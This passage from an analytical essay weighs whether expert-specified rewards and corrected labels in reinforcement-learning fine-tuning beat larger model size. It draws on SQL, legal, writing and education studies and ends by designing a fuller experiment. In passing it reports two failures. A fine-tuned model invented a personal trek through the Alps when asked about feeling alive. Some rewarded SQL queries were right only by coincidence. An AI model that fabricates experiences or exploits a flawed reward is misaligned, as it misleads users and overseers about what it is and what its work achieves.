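*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, isolates the value of expert corrections, although its task, translating questions into database queries, already had an answer key. The researchers audited about 2,500 examples from BIRD, a widely used training set, and found errors in more than half of the reference queries. After experts corrected these queries, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-235B on the original data and another on the corrected data.

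The corrections improved accuracy by 16% on a benchmark that the team had also corrected, and by 12% and 14% on two that it hadn't. The policy was the same size in both runs, so its capability can't explain the difference. OpenAI's o3, the model the team tried, couldn't have replaced the experts. It was usually right when it flagged an error, but it caught only 24.5% of the errors that people flagged.

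Expertise also improved the reward. The usual check runs the policy's query on one database and compares the result with the reference. In a pilot run, 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the correct query. One averaged the prices of individual items when the question was about whole orders, and it returned the right result only because every order in that database contained a single item. The researchers lowered the reward for such queries and added a rule-based reward for using the information supplied with the question.

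With both changes, their version of the open model Kimi-K2.6 scored 91.4%, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s. These two models are newer than the ones Bridgewater compared against, so the earlier result wasn't specific to older models. However, Kimi-K2.6 is itself very large, and neither study shows that a small policy with expert labels can beat a large one.

### A lead of one court case

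Scale AI trained a small policy, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, on only 51 cases to analyze tax disputes and other legal cases and predict who had won. The grader could see the true outcome and gave each analysis a single rating, using a rubric designed for law.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 71.79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.92% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 79.49% |

Scale AI concludes that a small model with a specialized rubric can match or outperform a much larger one. It reports a test set of 41 cases, but no whole number of cases out of 41 gives any of these percentages. They do match 28, 30 and 31 cases out of 39, so the small model's lead over GPT-4.1 may be one case. With 39 cases, each score has a standard error of more than six points, and the improvement over the untrained model is only three cases.

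The result is compatible with "match" but can't support "outperform". The experiment also didn't test whether lawyers were needed. Scale AI says its team designed the rubric for law but doesn't say that lawyers wrote it, and no run used a different rubric.

### Thirty billion parameters against 671 billion

The boldest comparison uses tasks without ground truth. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples to produce Rubicon. They compared it with DeepSeek-V3, a model 22 times its size, on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following.

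| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rubicon | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing | 77.8 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| WritingBench | 75.7 | 80.1 | 74.1 |
| Judgemark | 56.2 | 69.2 | 61.3 |
| EQ-Bench | 73.4 | 79.6 | 75.6 |
| IFEval | 83.6 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| Collie | 35.8 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| IFScale | 54.7 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| **Average** | 65.3 | 70.5 | 68.1 |

Rubicon leads by 2.4 points on average. It wins on the first four benchmarks and trails slightly on the three that test instruction following. Almost half of the total lead comes from Judgemark. The original Qwen model already beat DeepSeek-V3 on WritingBench and IFEval, so size mattered little on some of these benchmarks even before the fine-tuning.

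Rubicon is weak evidence for the value of experts in particular. People wrote some of its 10,000 rubrics, models wrote others, and people and models wrote some together. For creativity and empathy, experts chose the qualities to reward, and the developers then searched for examples of them. The study doesn't compare policies trained on human-written rubrics with policies trained on model-written ones. It reports that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains, regardless of who wrote them.

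An example from Rubicon shows how strongly a specification can shape a model, and how it can go wrong. The rubric specified a plain, restrained style and classed any hint of artificiality as a serious failure. When the original model was asked when it had felt most alive, it replied that it had no personal experiences. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps on which its body was "a symphony of ache". This answer sounds less like a chatbot's, but it is false and lacks the restraint the rubric specified.

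### Trained models against untrained ones

Most of these comparisons train the smaller or cheaper model for the task but only prompt the frontier model, so they show that training helps, but not that size matters less than training. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), a model with 14 billion parameters beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8 to 5.8 points on neuroscience questions, but the paper acknowledges that a frontier model with similar training would probably do better still.

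*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* allows a fairer comparison because it trained policies of different sizes with the same reward. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of writing, instruction following and general requests.

| Policy | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.4 | 60.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.7 | 65.4 | 4.7 |
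| Advantage of the larger model | 9.3 | 5.3 | |

The larger model was still 5.3 points ahead after both had been trained. Training made up for the sevenfold difference in size only when the trained small model was compared with the untrained large one, and even then unevenly. The trained small model scored higher in creative writing, 79.8 to 77.3, but much lower on Arena-Hard, 22.0 to 30.6.

GPT-5 wrote all of these criteria from the prompts alone, with no expert involved. A small model trained this way can therefore come close to a larger model without that training, even when no expert specifies the criteria. This makes similar results from Scale AI and Rubicon weaker evidence that expert specification matters.

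### Where specialists fall behind

Narrowly trained models have an advantage on narrow tests, but general models often beat them on broader ones. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of InnoSpark, a 235-billion-parameter model trained for education, with seven general models. In practical teaching, the InnoSpark models scored 87.5 and 87.3, in the middle of the group, while Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 94.6. The InnoSpark models came last in judging what would best support a student's development.

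Jiang and colleagues add that general models caught up with the education models within months of the latter's release, through ordinary updates. They suggest that specialization lasts longest where a standard answer makes correctness easy to check, as in mathematics, programming or diagnosis. This fits the evidence above well. Bridgewater's documents, the database queries and the court cases all had known answers during training, whereas Rubicon had only a small lead on tasks without them.

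*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found a larger gap. Four science-specialized models averaged 25.0% on its questions, while 24 general models averaged 37.3%. But the study acknowledges that the specialized models also differed from the general ones in size and training. Specialization also doesn't require expert specification, since a developer can train a model on textbooks without asking an expert what good work is.

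*MedMeta* (2026) controls for this better by comparing Google's medical model, MedGemma, with its general counterpart, Gemma. The task was to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher when both models worked from memory. When both received the source material, neither experts nor model judges found a significant difference. A developer could therefore supply much of what medical training had added by including the relevant knowledge in the prompt.

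Newer models might therefore need less expert guidance, but the finance results don't show this yet. Claude Opus 4.8, the newest of the five, had the lowest score with a plain prompt and gained the most from the investors' instructions. The results probably differ because medical knowledge is public, so a better general model may know more of it, but the model can't learn which listings a particular firm's investors find boring unless somebody tells it.

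Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Scale AI, which reported the legal test, sells expert data and training, and Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning. Companies that sell these services have little reason to publish a test in which a frontier model with a good prompt was enough, though that doesn't make their results wrong. Zhu and colleagues released their code and corrected data, so other researchers can check at least that study.

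### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both the source of the criteria and the size of the models while training policies on tasks without ground truth. An experiment that did so could compare three sources of criteria: experts, a frontier model alone, and the same model with expert answers. It would combine each source with three sizes of policy and three graders of different capability, for 27 combinations. Separating real differences from chance would take at least three runs of each combination, or 81 in all.

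The prompts, the amount of training and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint should be the same throughout. The experiment should also include a frontier model that has the experts' criteria in its instructions but hasn't been fine-tuned. Bridgewater's results suggest that this model would be competitive with the fine-tuned ones, and it is the cheapest option for most developers.

Experts would then have to judge the responses without a rubric and without knowing which policy wrote them. Model judges aren't a safe substitute. When a jury of frontier models graded the research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, its kappa with the human consensus was only 0.297. The judges should also be different people from the experts who wrote the criteria. Otherwise, policies trained on those criteria would have an advantage just from having learned the judges' tastes.

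*RAR^2* shows that such judging is practical. The paper compares two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, one trained with an ordinary rubric reward and the other with the paper's modified version. Each copy answered 100 health questions from HealthBench and 100 law and finance questions from PRBench. Experts compared the answers in random order without knowing which method had produced them. On the health questions, they preferred the modified reward's answer in 72 pairs and the ordinary reward's in 9, with the rest tied. On the law and finance questions, they preferred the modified reward's answer in 79 pairs and the ordinary reward's in 18.

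Differences this large show up clearly in 100 pairs, but smaller ones don't. If experts preferred one policy 55% of the time, the result would need about 400 pairs to be two standard errors from an even split. Comparing each of the 27 combinations with a common set of reference responses would then take 10,800 judgments. At ten minutes each, that is 1,800 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one expert.

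The most useful result would show whether the benefit of expert criteria depends on policy size. If the criteria helped small policies a great deal and large ones hardly at all, the claim that expert specification matters more than model size would become less true as models improved. If they helped policies of every size equally, developers would have a lasting reason to pay for them.

### A narrower claim

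The evidence supports only a limited claim: when good work depends on judgments that neither the prompt nor public sources contain, giving those judgments to a capable model tends to help more than switching to a somewhat better model. The evidence is strongest for graders. For policies, it comes mostly from tasks where experts had supplied an answer key.

This version doesn't require experts to write every criterion, since a model can often derive criteria from experts' answers, labels or published work. It also doesn't imply that a small policy is good enough, since the larger model still performed better in the one comparison above where both sizes received the same training.

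It makes sense for a developer to pay for expert instructions before paying for training. An expert can write instructions for a frontier model in a few hours. At Bridgewater, such instructions accounted for 29 points, and the trained model led by a further 6.5. Training makes sense if the frontier model still falls short with those instructions, or if the task will be done so often that a 13.8-fold saving pays for the labels.
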